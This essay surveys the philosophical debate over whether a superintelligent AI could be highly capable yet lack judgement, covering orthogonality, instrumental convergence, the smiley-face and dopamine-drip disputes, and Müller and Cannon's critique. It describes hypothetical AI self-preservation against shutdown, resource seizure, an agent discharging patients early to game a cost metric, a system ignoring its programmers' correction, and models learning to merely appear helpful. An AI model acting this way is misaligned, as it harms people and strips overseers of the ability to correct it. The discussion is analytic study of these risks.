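# AI capability and sound judgement: whether powerful systems can be error-prone

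## What capability, judgement and error mean in this debate

One question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) is whether a machine could far surpass people at intellectual work and still make serious, even foolish, mistakes. The question matters because well-known arguments that superhuman machines would be dangerous usually depict them as extremely competent. Everyday speech tends to merge capability and judgement, but this debate has to keep them apart. Capability is what a system can do at its best on a given kind of task, as distinct from how dependably it does so. Judgement is choosing well where no rule settles the matter, which means working out what is relevant, what is worth pursuing and what to do, and recognising when not to trust oneself.

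Some people argue that a superintelligent machine would be too clever to do anything as stupid as wrecking the world for a trivial aim. Others argue that if a machine does stupid things, it is neither superintelligent nor a threat.

### Superintelligence and its goals

Superintelligence usually means an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The breadth is essential because, as the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture, computers have long beaten people in narrow fields from arithmetic to chess. Without it, the definition would include a pocket calculator. Wilks also noted that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague.

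It is unclear whether a system must have sound judgement to count as superintelligent. An early paper by Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, listed "general wisdom and social skills" among the fields in which a superintelligence outdoes the best human brains, so a machine without wisdom would not qualify. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, instead describes an organisation with enough collective intelligence to count as superintelligent that still gets a few large questions entirely wrong, neglects precautions against catastrophe, and grows explosively for a short time before it collapses. Bostrom concludes that powerful intelligent systems can exist that are "neither inherently good nor reliably wise". The book also allows for different forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, one form can do intellectual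 work that humans cannot do in practice, but is not necessarily better or faster at the things humans can do.

Arguments about what such a machine would do rely on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. If a woman saves money to visit her grandchildren, the visit is a final goal, or close to one, and saving the money is an instrumental goal.

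*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. Bostrom's examples are a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and a machine that aims to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can reach. Under the thesis, either could be arbitrarily intelligent. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have room for very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only what is logically possible, not which goals engineers will in fact produce.

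Part of the support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a mind could learn any number of facts without its desires changing. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate on their own. A strong enough standing desire could outweigh such beliefs, a very intelligent mind might never form them, or it might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

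Some critics charge that the wider argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, but Bostrom explicitly defines it in the thesis as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. He shows how narrow this definition is with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought the man was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but notes that the man could still be an excellent planner and therefore intelligent in the relevant sense.

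The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate, or instrumental, goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi places no value on its own existence, but it will calculate no more decimals if someone switches it off, and it will calculate more of them with more computers. It therefore has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire computers, and in some situations people would be an obstacle to both.

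One of Bostrom's footnotes describes an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips that meet a specification. After making them, the agent repeatedly checks their number and quality, and it keeps acquiring resources for further checks. A bystander would call this idiotic, but it is not a mistake relative to the agent's goal, because each check makes success very slightly more certain and the agent has no other goal to pursue.

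Whether an action is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. An agent errs by the standard of its own goal when its action serves that goal badly, and by the standard of the people it works for when it does something they did not want. Researchers call a system misaligned when it has aims, or tendencies to act, that its developers did not intend. An agent might therefore be misaligned yet make no errors by its own standard, or make many errors while having exactly the aims its developers intended.

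### Cleverness without judgement

The idea that someone can be brilliant but lack judgement is much older than computing. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, from about 350 BC, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set oneself. He thinks cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. In his example, a clever bad man calculates correctly and gets exactly what he set out to get, but it is "a great evil" for him. Aristotle concludes that practical wisdom requires good character as well as cleverness, because vice corrupts a person's view of what is worth aiming at.

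Aristotle also thinks a clever person can lack practical wisdom without being wicked, because action concerns particular cases, and becoming familiar with them takes time. Someone who knows that chicken is healthy will do more for people's health than someone who knows that light meats are healthy but not which meats are light. He thinks this is also why young people become good mathematicians but not people of practical wisdom. Mathematics deals with abstractions, while practical wisdom requires experience they haven't lived long enough to gain.

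Some two thousand years later, Immanuel Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason*, defined judgement as the talent for telling whether a given case falls under a rule. The understanding supplies the rules, but Kant argued that no set of rules could replace this talent. Suppose a hospital has a rule that staff may send stable patients home. Somebody has to decide whether a particular patient is stable. The hospital could add a rule defining "stable", but somebody would then have to apply that definition to the patient, and the same would be true of any further rule. People can therefore practise judgement but cannot learn it as a doctrine. A physician, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still blunder in applying them, through lack of either natural judgement or practice on real cases. Kant calls the lack of judgement stupidity and remarks that very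 learned people often suffer from it. Dubouclez (2022), in a French article on Kant, infers that if judging is a natural gift, a good deal of human knowledge may be theory that nobody can put to use.

It is not obvious how far Kant's argument applies to machines. It counts most directly against a program that consists of explicit rules, whereas present-day AI systems learn largely from examples. Kant thought the great use of examples was to sharpen judgement, although he also thought they could not make up for a missing talent for it.

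The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith applied a distinction of this kind to AI in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk he gave on the same theme, defines reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel. It defines judgment (his spelling) as deliberative thought that is dispassionate, suits the situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith expected AI to produce world-changing reckoning systems but saw nothing in the field that approached judgment. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after his death, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that he thought a system with judgment must be able to distinguish the world from its own representation of it, and that the difference must matter to it. Mitchell thinks his assessment of the field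 still holds.

People who agree that nothing matters to a machine disagree about whether that is reassuring. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whom Mitchell quotes, thought it was, arguing that robots will not take over because they could not care less. Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment, and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Mitchell also quotes, fears "machine stupidity" far more than machine intelligence. Bostrom's theses require only that a machine have a goal that steers its planning, not that it care about anything in Smith's sense.

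Smith's standard is also very high. He offered it as an ideal for human thinking, and people routinely fall short of it. A system could lack judgment as he defines it and still make fewer bad decisions than the people it replaced, so his claim is not a forecast of how often machines will go wrong.

### Four things a judgement can be about

Aristotle, Kant and Smith each use one name for several abilities. For this puzzle, it helps to separate them by subject matter. A judgement can be about what an instruction means, which goals are worth pursuing, which methods will work, or how far to trust one's own conclusions.

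In an invented case, a hospital manager tells an AI agent to cut the hospital's costs. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools, in this case the hospital's scheduling and payment software. The agent starts sending surgical patients home a day earlier. Spending on the surgical wards falls, but over the following weeks a number of the patients come back through the emergency department, sicker than before. Any of four quite different failures could have caused this.

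The agent may have misunderstood the instruction. The manager meant the whole cost of treating a patient, from admission to recovery. Because she had just been talking about the surgical wards, the agent thought she meant only the wards' budget, not the emergency department's. It was trying to do what she wanted, and its plan was sensible given how it understood her words.

Alternatively, the agent understood perfectly well that the manager wanted savings that left patients no worse off, and could have explained this more clearly than she could. But its training left it with a different final goal, which was to lower the figure in the surgical accounts. Patients who return as emergencies appear in a different set of accounts, so the agent foresaw the returns and went ahead. This is a failure of judgement about ends, the same failure as the clever bad man's. The agent calculated correctly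 and its plan worked, and the result was wrong only by the standards of the manager or the patients.

In another version, the agent understood the instruction and had the right goal, which was to lower costs without leaving patients worse off. It predicted that patients would recover as well at home as on the ward. They did not, because many of them lived alone and had nobody to notice an infected wound. The agent chose a means that did not work. Aristotle's man who knows about light meats but not about chicken and Kant's learned physician make the same kind of mistake.

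Finally, suppose the prediction was a reasonable guess given the agent's evidence. The agent had records from another hospital, with younger patients, which suggested that early discharge was safe. A cautious administrator with the same records would have tried the change on one ward for a month, or asked a surgeon. The agent changed the schedule on every ward overnight. It acted with much more confidence than the evidence justified, which is a failure to judge its own reliability.

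An observer who sees only the early discharges and the readmissions cannot tell these cases apart, but their remedies differ. A more careful instruction would help with the misreading but not with the agent that never shared the manager's aim. Better medical data might correct the bad prediction. Requiring the agent to run a trial first would limit the damage from overconfidence and probably from the bad prediction. Real failures can combine several of these problems, as when an agent misreads a request and is too sure of its reading to ask.

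### What the orthogonality thesis covers

The orthogonality thesis concerns only one of these four subjects, an agent's ends. It implies that an agent could be extremely good at planning and have the surgical accounts, sand or paperclips as its final goal. The agent could even know what is worth pursuing and not pursue it. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) suggests that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would still determine its motivations.

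The remaining subjects belong on the graph's other axis, intelligence. Bostrom uses that word for skill at choosing methods that work. Interpreting an instruction consists largely of predicting what the speaker would and would not welcome, and judging one's own reliability consists largely of predicting one's own mistakes, so both seem to fall under intelligence too. The orthogonality thesis then allows any level of these skills to accompany any goal, including levels at which the agent makes many mistakes. It also does not imply that an agent which plans brilliantly must read instructions well or know when to ask for help.

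Bostrom allows that a superintelligent agent could have flaws. He writes in brackets that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". He also gives a reason why some flaws might persist. A shrewd bookmaker can exploit an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent by offering a set of bets that each look favourable to the agent and together guarantee it a loss. But an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent, and correcting them takes effort. A capable agent may therefore have no good reason to remove every inconsistency from its thinking.

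The instrumental convergence thesis does rely on judgement about means, since an agent has to notice that more computers or a disabled off-switch would serve its goal. Bostrom claims that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such reasons. Superintelligence is defined relative to human performance, and a machine could greatly exceed that performance at reading instructions, forecasting results and gauging its own reliability while still getting some cases wrong. Neither thesis specifies how many cases those would be, or whether they would be important.

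## The objection that a superintelligence could not misunderstand us so badly

The best-known illustrations of the danger share a plot. People ask a very powerful machine for something harmless, such as happiness, and it gives them something horrible that fits the words of the request. Many readers find this absurd, and since at least 2006 several writers have turned the reaction into an argument with three premises:

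1. The feared system is clever enough to overpower humanity.
2. The terrible thing it does rests on an elementary misreading of what people wanted.
3. Nothing that clever would misread people so badly.

If all three are true, the scenario contradicts itself and nobody needs to worry about it.

One argument for premise 3 is that a system would have to predict what people will notice, believe and resist in order to overpower humanity, and interpreting a request takes much the same skill. A machine that could persuade an engineer not to switch it off, but could not work out what she meant by "make people happy", would have a very odd gap in its abilities. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, so a machine with a gap that large might not count as superintelligent.

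Even if the argument is sound, it rules out only catastrophes that come from misunderstanding, not those caused by a machine that has bad aims for some other reason.

### Smiley faces, strawberries and happy people

An early version of the objection came out of a dispute over a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of superintelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence with such values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

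In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Bill Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one, which even a simple neural network could learn to do. In an email during the same dispute, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting that machines trained by reward must fail at intelligence, or that they could succeed at intelligence and still fail at friendliness. The smiley-face example seemed to Hibbard to assume a machine that was intelligent in general, with one absurd exception in the part that recognises people and their emotions.

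The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) named the puzzle in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". In his example, scientists order a machine to make all people happy. It could kill everyone, since "all people are happy" is trivially true when there are no people. It could also lobotomise everyone, surgically fix permanent smiles on their faces, or give them a daily cocktail of drugs, and it would choose only by which method was fastest or cheapest.

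Yampolskiy treats the lack of common sense as a danger and reviews dozens of proposed remedies, from legal limits on computer processors to merging people with machines. He mentions Premise 3 only in passing, as one way of denying that there is a problem, on the grounds that a superintelligent machine may by definition have at least as much common sense as an average person.

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), starts from Elon Musk's story about an AI that picks strawberries and decides to cover the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang's complaint is that the machine lacks insight, not that it misunderstands language. By insight he means the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. The machine can solve problems that no human can, but it cannot step back and ask whether its current course is a good idea, as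 nearly every adult has done.

Chiang found that combination odd until it struck him that corporations already show it. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He concludes that technologists have modelled their idea of a superintelligence on their own companies. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to the essay, identifies this as an argument from psychological projection. Such an argument might explain why people hold a fear, but it cannot settle whether the fear is justified. The corporate example counts against premise 3, because it describes a powerful and effective entity that keeps doing harm even though the people inside it understand the harm well.

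The psychologist Steven Pinker made the charge of contradiction most bluntly, in a book extract that Popular Science published in 2018 as *We're told to fear robots*. He calls the stories of paperclips, drips and smiley faces self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, but so imbecilic that it wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argues separately that they require humans gifted enough to build the machine and foolish enough not to test it. His main support for premise 3 is that the abilities to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to interpret a speaker's intentions in context are part of intelligence, rather than extras that engineers might forget to install. He says a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter over its head only in a television comedy.

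Pinker repeated the argument a year later, in nearly the same words, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. In both versions, he also objects that stories of robots seizing power confuse intelligence with motivation. Goals, he writes, are "extraneous to the intelligence", and being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is a problem for his argument, because if he is right, a machine could be superb at interpreting what people intend without wanting to do it.

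### Loosemore's maverick nanny

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) went further than the others and tried to identify the assumption about machine design that makes such stories look plausible. The nanny of his title is an AI that is meant by its programmers to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. He also discusses a variant by the writer Luke Muehlhauser, in which a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore observes that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, yet Muehlhauser attributes the idea to a machine he calls superintelligent.

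Loosemore thinks these stories assume a particular kind of machine, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its basic elements are symbols, each of which stands fairly transparently for something in the world. Logical rules combine the symbols into statements, each with some degree of truth, and derive further statements from them. The machine's goals are also such statements. A planner breaks a goal into smaller steps, a utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and the machine does whatever it expects to produce the highest number. In such a machine, everything people mean by happiness has to fit into one formal definition, and a mistake in that definition affects everything the machine does.

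Loosemore contrasts logical AI with what he calls swarm relaxation. In a swarm relaxation system, the elements need not stand for anything in particular, and the system settles on an interpretation by satisfying a very large number of weak constraints at once. In a nanny AI of this type, the idea of happiness would be loosely tied to thousands of others, including consent, health, friendship and the absence of screaming. The system would reject a plan that fitted one of those associations but violated most of the rest. Loosemore notes that nobody has built a logical AI that works at a human level, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people are all swarm relaxation systems.

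Loosemore's paper centres on what he calls the "doctrine of logical infallibility", a habit he thinks people wrongly build into the imagined logical machine. Once a machine with this habit has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning might be wrong, whatever the evidence. It need not be certain of everything, because its conclusions may carry probabilities. Loosemore argues that a superintelligence could not operate like this because it would know too much about its own weaknesses. It would know that some of its abstract symbols have no clear meaning, that new information can overturn old knowledge, that its probabilities contain errors, and that its designers keep revising its reasoning engine. It would also know that limited resources force it to cut searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the answer.

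He then imagines the programmers reminding the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, telling it that a design error has made it act against their intentions, and asking it to abandon the drip. Loosemore thinks the story makes sense only if the nanny replies, "I don't care." In his view that reply would be a contradiction, because the machine would know that it was fallible and act as if it were not. He adds that it would probably notice the contradiction itself and redesign itself along swarm relaxation lines to remove it.

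Loosemore also discusses a safeguard that Yudkowsky had considered, code that makes the machine check its plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky worried that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might find it easiest to rewire the programmers. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire them first. The answer depends on how the engineers build the check. Rewiring people is one way to raise a satisfaction score, but it would break a rule that the machine must consult people before any action that affects them. Yudkowsky's example shows that maximising a satisfaction score is dangerous, but it does not show that engineers could never build a machine that follows the consultation rule.

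### Understanding a wish without being moved by it

The usual reply to all these writers is that premise 2 is false. Like the hospital agent that pursued the surgical accounts, the machine in the story may know exactly what people meant but have a different goal.

A superintelligence might understand what we want and have no interest in it. Suppose someone wishes for a superintelligent genie to fulfill her values, and the result is a disaster. She reasons that a superintelligence must have been smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and that it cannot have hated her, since nobody designed it to. All of this could be true of a genie that was indifferent to her wish.

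In a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky explains that the point is easy to miss because even competent programmers drift into imagining an AI as a ghost in the machine, a sensible being who receives the program as instructions and can correct the programmer's mistakes. Yudkowsky (2006) had put this more briefly in an email to Hibbard headed *Re: Two draft papers*: "The AI *is* the code." If the program steers towards smiley faces, there is no separate mind inside the AI to overrule it. He also suggested that people judge how stupid an outcome is by how far it lies from their own goals. Filling the galaxy with smiley faces looks idiotic because it is so far from anything a person would want, but that distance does not measure how well the machine plans.

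George Dantzig developed an important mathematical method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. According to one story, he used it to plan his own weight-loss diet, and the result called for 500 gallons of vinegar. The program had calculated correctly, and its answer was the best one to the problem as Dantzig had stated it, but that was not the problem he cared about. He could safely ignore the answer because the computer only printed it.

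An objector might ask why the builders could not simply instruct the machine to adopt their real values once it is clever enough to work them out. In principle they could, and that might be a good idea. But they would have to build the instruction into the system at the start, in a form that actually governs what it does, when the system may not yet understand what "real values" means. If they get the instruction slightly wrong, the finished superintelligence will understand their mistake perfectly but may have no reason to correct it.

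Some of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Loosemore complains that his opponents redefine it so that a fanatical optimiser counts as intelligent. Anyone who agrees with him can call the nanny AI stupid, but that doesn't make it less dangerous if it can still predict and plan well enough to achieve its goals.

The reply requires giving up some of the stories as people usually tell them. A machine that puts everyone on a drip because it believes they asked for it is as implausible as Pinker and Loosemore think. Yampolskiy's list is misleading if it suggests a machine that tries to carry out an order but misunderstands it. His examples work only if the order was turned into a goal with different content, and somebody has to explain how that would happen.

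### Where the smiley-face error enters

The explanation in Hibbard's case is that the error enters during training. Yudkowsky (2006), in a second email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, worked through an example with labelled pictures. In the first set, people have marked three pictures of smiles "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car "minus". A learning program looks for a rule that reproduces those labels. The system then grows into a superintelligence and meets eighteen new things, including three smiley faces. At least two rules fit everything it saw in training:

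| Things to classify | Seen in training? | "A smiling human" | "Anything smile-shaped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles | Yes | Plus | Plus |
| 12 dogs, cats, boats and a car | Yes | Minus | Minus |
| 2 new human smiles | No | Plus | Plus |
| 3 smiley faces | No | Minus | Plus |
| 13 new animals, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | No | Minus | Minus |

The training pictures cannot show which rule the people had in mind, because the two rules agree on all fifteen. Each of the eighteen new things could be a plus or a minus, so 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, ways of labelling them are consistent with the training set. Nearly all are arbitrary, and a learning program that prefers simple rules would avoid them. But a preference for simplicity does not favour "a smiling human" over "anything smile-shaped", and might favour the second.

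Yudkowsky agrees with Hibbard that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a human smile. A system can do that from the pictures alone, but to sort them into wanted and unwanted, it also needs information about what its makers want. He illustrates this with an often-repeated and perhaps apocryphal story about a US Army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. If its makers had wanted a weather detector and had used the same photographs and labels, a network that learned to spot tanks would have looked stupid instead. A neural network the size of a planet, given the same examples, could have gone wrong in the same way.

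The order of events matters too. At first the system cannot manufacture molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they do not count. The faulty rule does no visible harm and becomes the source of the system's rewards. Later the system learns a great deal about people, including what they meant by their labels. That knowledge improves its predictions of what people will do but does not change the reward rule. By the time it can build the smiley faces, people's frowns count for very little against the enormous number of smiles it can make.

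This also shows what was right in Hibbard's complaint. If engineers hard-wire the happiness detector and then let the rest of the machine grow, the detector stays as crude as it was at the start. It cannot distinguish a face from a smiley, although the system around it can. His two assumptions therefore describe different parts of the same machine and do not conflict.

By 2006 Hibbard had abandoned hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he proposed that one set of learning processes should keep updating its idea of human happiness according to whether people agreed with it, and that another should learn behaviour that makes people happy by that definition. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement, because the machine could fill the galaxy with tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" His objection holds if the system learns a rule for "agreement" from examples and the rule is then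 frozen, but it is less convincing if people can keep correcting the system as its powers grow. A system that becomes powerful gradually might start by putting up posters of grinning faces, and somebody could tell it to stop. Yudkowsky's scenario relies on the system passing quickly from being unable to make such fakes to being beyond correction.

### How much of Loosemore's argument survives

The argument about fallibility fails against a machine with a fixed goal. Suppose the nanny's final goal is to keep dopamine in human brains above a certain level. If the programmers tell her that this was a design error, she can agree that they are fallible, that they meant something else and that they now regret it. None of this is evidence that the drip will fail to raise dopamine. When she says "I don't care", she is reporting her goal accurately, not claiming to be infallible. Loosemore treats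 a mistake by the programmers as if it were a mistake in the nanny's reasoning.

She would also have no reason to redesign herself. To see the drip as a defect, she would need some standard other than the dopamine level. Loosemore's argument assumes that reflection alone could give a machine such a standard, which is a further question.

Loosemore is right about a system with a different kind of goal. Suppose the nanny's goal is to do what people actually want, and she can only estimate what that is. A protest is then evidence about the goal itself. Say she is 99 per cent sure that people would welcome a plan, which would then be worth 10 points, and sees a 1 per cent chance that they would regard it as a disaster worth minus 200. If she acts at once, she can expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9 points. If she asks first, gets an honest answer and acts only on a yes, she can expect 0.99 ×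 10 = 9.9. Asking is worthwhile if it reduces the expected score by less than 2 points, even though she was nearly certain. A nanny with this goal who dismissed her programmers' protests would be making exactly the error Loosemore describes. So a system's knowledge of its own fallibility can make it safer, provided that its goal depends on something it could be wrong about, such as what people want.

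Loosemore has another argument that does not depend on infallibility. If a machine understands happiness so crudely that it sees nothing wrong with the drip, there is no obvious reason for it to understand deception, politics or engineering any better. People who tell the story need to explain why the crudeness stays in one place. The frozen detector is one explanation, since engineers built that part separately and stopped improving it. In a swarm relaxation system, motives come from the same web of associations as everything else, so it is harder to imagine the crudeness staying in one part.

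Loosemore's guess about architecture has also held up fairly well. The most capable AI systems today are large neural networks, and their developers do not write goals into them as logical statements. But a system of his preferred type is not necessarily safe. His own examples of swarm relaxation are human beings, and some of them hurt others despite understanding consent and protest as well as anyone could. His argument also has little force against the idea that an AI would seek resources, which he dismisses as resting on the same doctrine. An agent can acquire computers because they serve its goal, without misreading an instruction or thinking itself infallible.

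### What language models changed

For most of this dispute, no machine could understand an ordinary request, so both sides had to imagine one that could. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text written by people, now can. A chatbot asked how to make a lonely uncle happier will suggest visits and phone calls, and if asked whether to put him on a dopamine drip, it will advise against it. These systems learned to interpret everyday instructions well before they were superhuman at most things. This supports premise 3 in a modest form. It also bears on the smiley-face story, in which the system acquires its goal while it is still too primitive to know what people mean.

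In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than older writing about AI risk, including Yudkowsky's, had suggested. Specifying them meant producing a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones roughly as people do. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released that March, could already do this about as well as an ordinary person by answering questions about the outcomes. Since GPT-4 was plainly not a superintelligence, Barnett inferred that people could have a usable specification of human values before they had dangerous machines. He did not claim that the older writers had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, or that a machine that can state human values must act on them.

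Yudkowsky answered that getting a concept into a system's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that the second had always been the hard part. This answers Hibbard or Pinker well, but it only partly answers Barnett, who argued that engineers now have something to aim the preferences at. A better answer to Barnett is that a judge can be reliable on ordinary cases but unreliable on the strange ones that a powerful optimiser would seek out. If a system searches millions of possible plans for the one a language model rates most highly, it may find one that the model has overrated, much as the smiley faces would have scored well with Hibbard's detector.

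Developers have already used a model's understanding to shape its behaviour. In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the revised answers. Later, a model's judgements about which of two answers better fits the principles serve as the reward. This requires no ghost in the machine, because one piece of software checks the output of another, much as Loosemore suggested. But the model still learns its tendencies from examples and can generalise them wrongly.

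Whether understanding human concepts makes a system more likely to be motivated by them depends largely on which rules training tends to find. A network that already has a rich concept of a happy person does not need to form a crude one from fifteen pictures, and a few examples may be enough to point it to the concept people have in mind. But a language model also has a rich concept of what its trainers will approve of, so better understanding makes it easier to learn either rule, being helpful or appearing helpful to the trainer. Most training examples reward both equally and so do not separate them, just as Yudkowsky's pictures did not separate smiles from smile shapes.

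In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how human-like an AI's motives would have to be for it to be safe. He argued that a system with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, above all those where it could do enormous damage. This is a lower standard than sharing every human value, and a grasp of ordinary language helps a system meet it, because it can at least identify what the instruction "do not do that" covers. But developers cannot safely give a system real chances to do enormous damage during training, so they have to rely on its behaviour in milder cases carrying over.

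## Whether greater intelligence would lead a system to revise its goals

Loosemore's nanny could admit that her programmers had made a mistake and carry on with the drip, because dopamine was her only standard for judging it. People seem able to question their own goals. Someone who has spent twenty years getting rich can decide that the money was not worth it and live differently. A superintelligent machine should be able to question the value of paperclips in the same way, and if it reasons better than people do, one might expect it to give them up.

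### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, used this expectation to criticise the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct that argument from two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The argument's conclusion is that an AI nobody can stop might pursue a goal incompatible with human survival.

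Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. Defenders of the singularity claim imagine a mind like ours with much more of everything. This is general intelligence, which on their account includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. A machine with more of it gets better at reaching its goal without having to evaluate that goal.

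If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence does not solve the problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for one part of the machine's mind, while the danger depends on what the whole mind would do.

The natural way to repair the argument is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis must claim that a mind capable of reflecting on its goals could still have any goal at all. Müller and Cannon find this implausible because people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. They think even a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reconsider, and they see no reason why a far greater intellect could not.

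Suppose "intelligence" in the singularity claim means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. The singularity claim must then be that this skill is enough to put a machine beyond human control. Programs that play chess and Go already have superhuman skill of this kind and threaten nobody, since a chess program has no information about the world outside the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous after it works out that more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would help it win. But that computer has considered what is relevant beyond the game itself. For Müller and Cannon, this ability is a mark of general intelligence, and a machine that has it should also be able to consider whether winning at chess matters.

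They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem of fighting and staying alive remains roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

The comparison does not quite support their conclusion. The general thinks far more broadly than the soldier, but she gives up the battle to win the war, and she treats winning the war as fixed, just as he treats his order. To reflect on her final goal, she would have to ask whether her side deserved to win, and a brilliant general might never ask that. Likewise, an adult who lets a child win at chess, another of their examples, may have wanted a pleasant afternoon all along. In a 2021 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, they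 conceded to a critic who made a similar point that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, or of whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge anything at all.

This dispute builds on an older one about whether reason can criticise a person's goals or only their choice of means. Some philosophers hold that it can criticise only means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains, that view seems to threaten the idea that morality has rational authority over us. Others would count working out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, an option that *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises. Anyone who defines intelligence that way can deny that a paperclip maximiser is superintelligent, but the definition does not prevent anyone from building a machine that has the other abilities and lacks that one.

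### The thoughts of a Go-playing superintelligence

Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo whose goal is to win at Go. They list fourteen thoughts and sort them by whether the machine could have them under the standard argument. The machine is supposed to be able to have four of them: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would help it achieve its goals, and that killing all humans would improve its chances.

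The machine supposedly cannot have the other ten thoughts, which include that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing people should be avoided because it hurts them, that some things are more important than winning at Go, and that some goals are better than others. A machine that can plan a bank robbery must understand a lot about people, so it would be strange if it could not grasp that stabbing hurts them. The line between the two lists looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

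They do not infer that AI is safe. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, which might amount to a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. For example, a system that manages a national electricity grid could cause a deadly blackout without reflecting on anything. They regard this as a different problem from losing control of a superintelligence, and think it would need different methods of control. They also accept that the classical argument may be sound, or that someone may find a better one.

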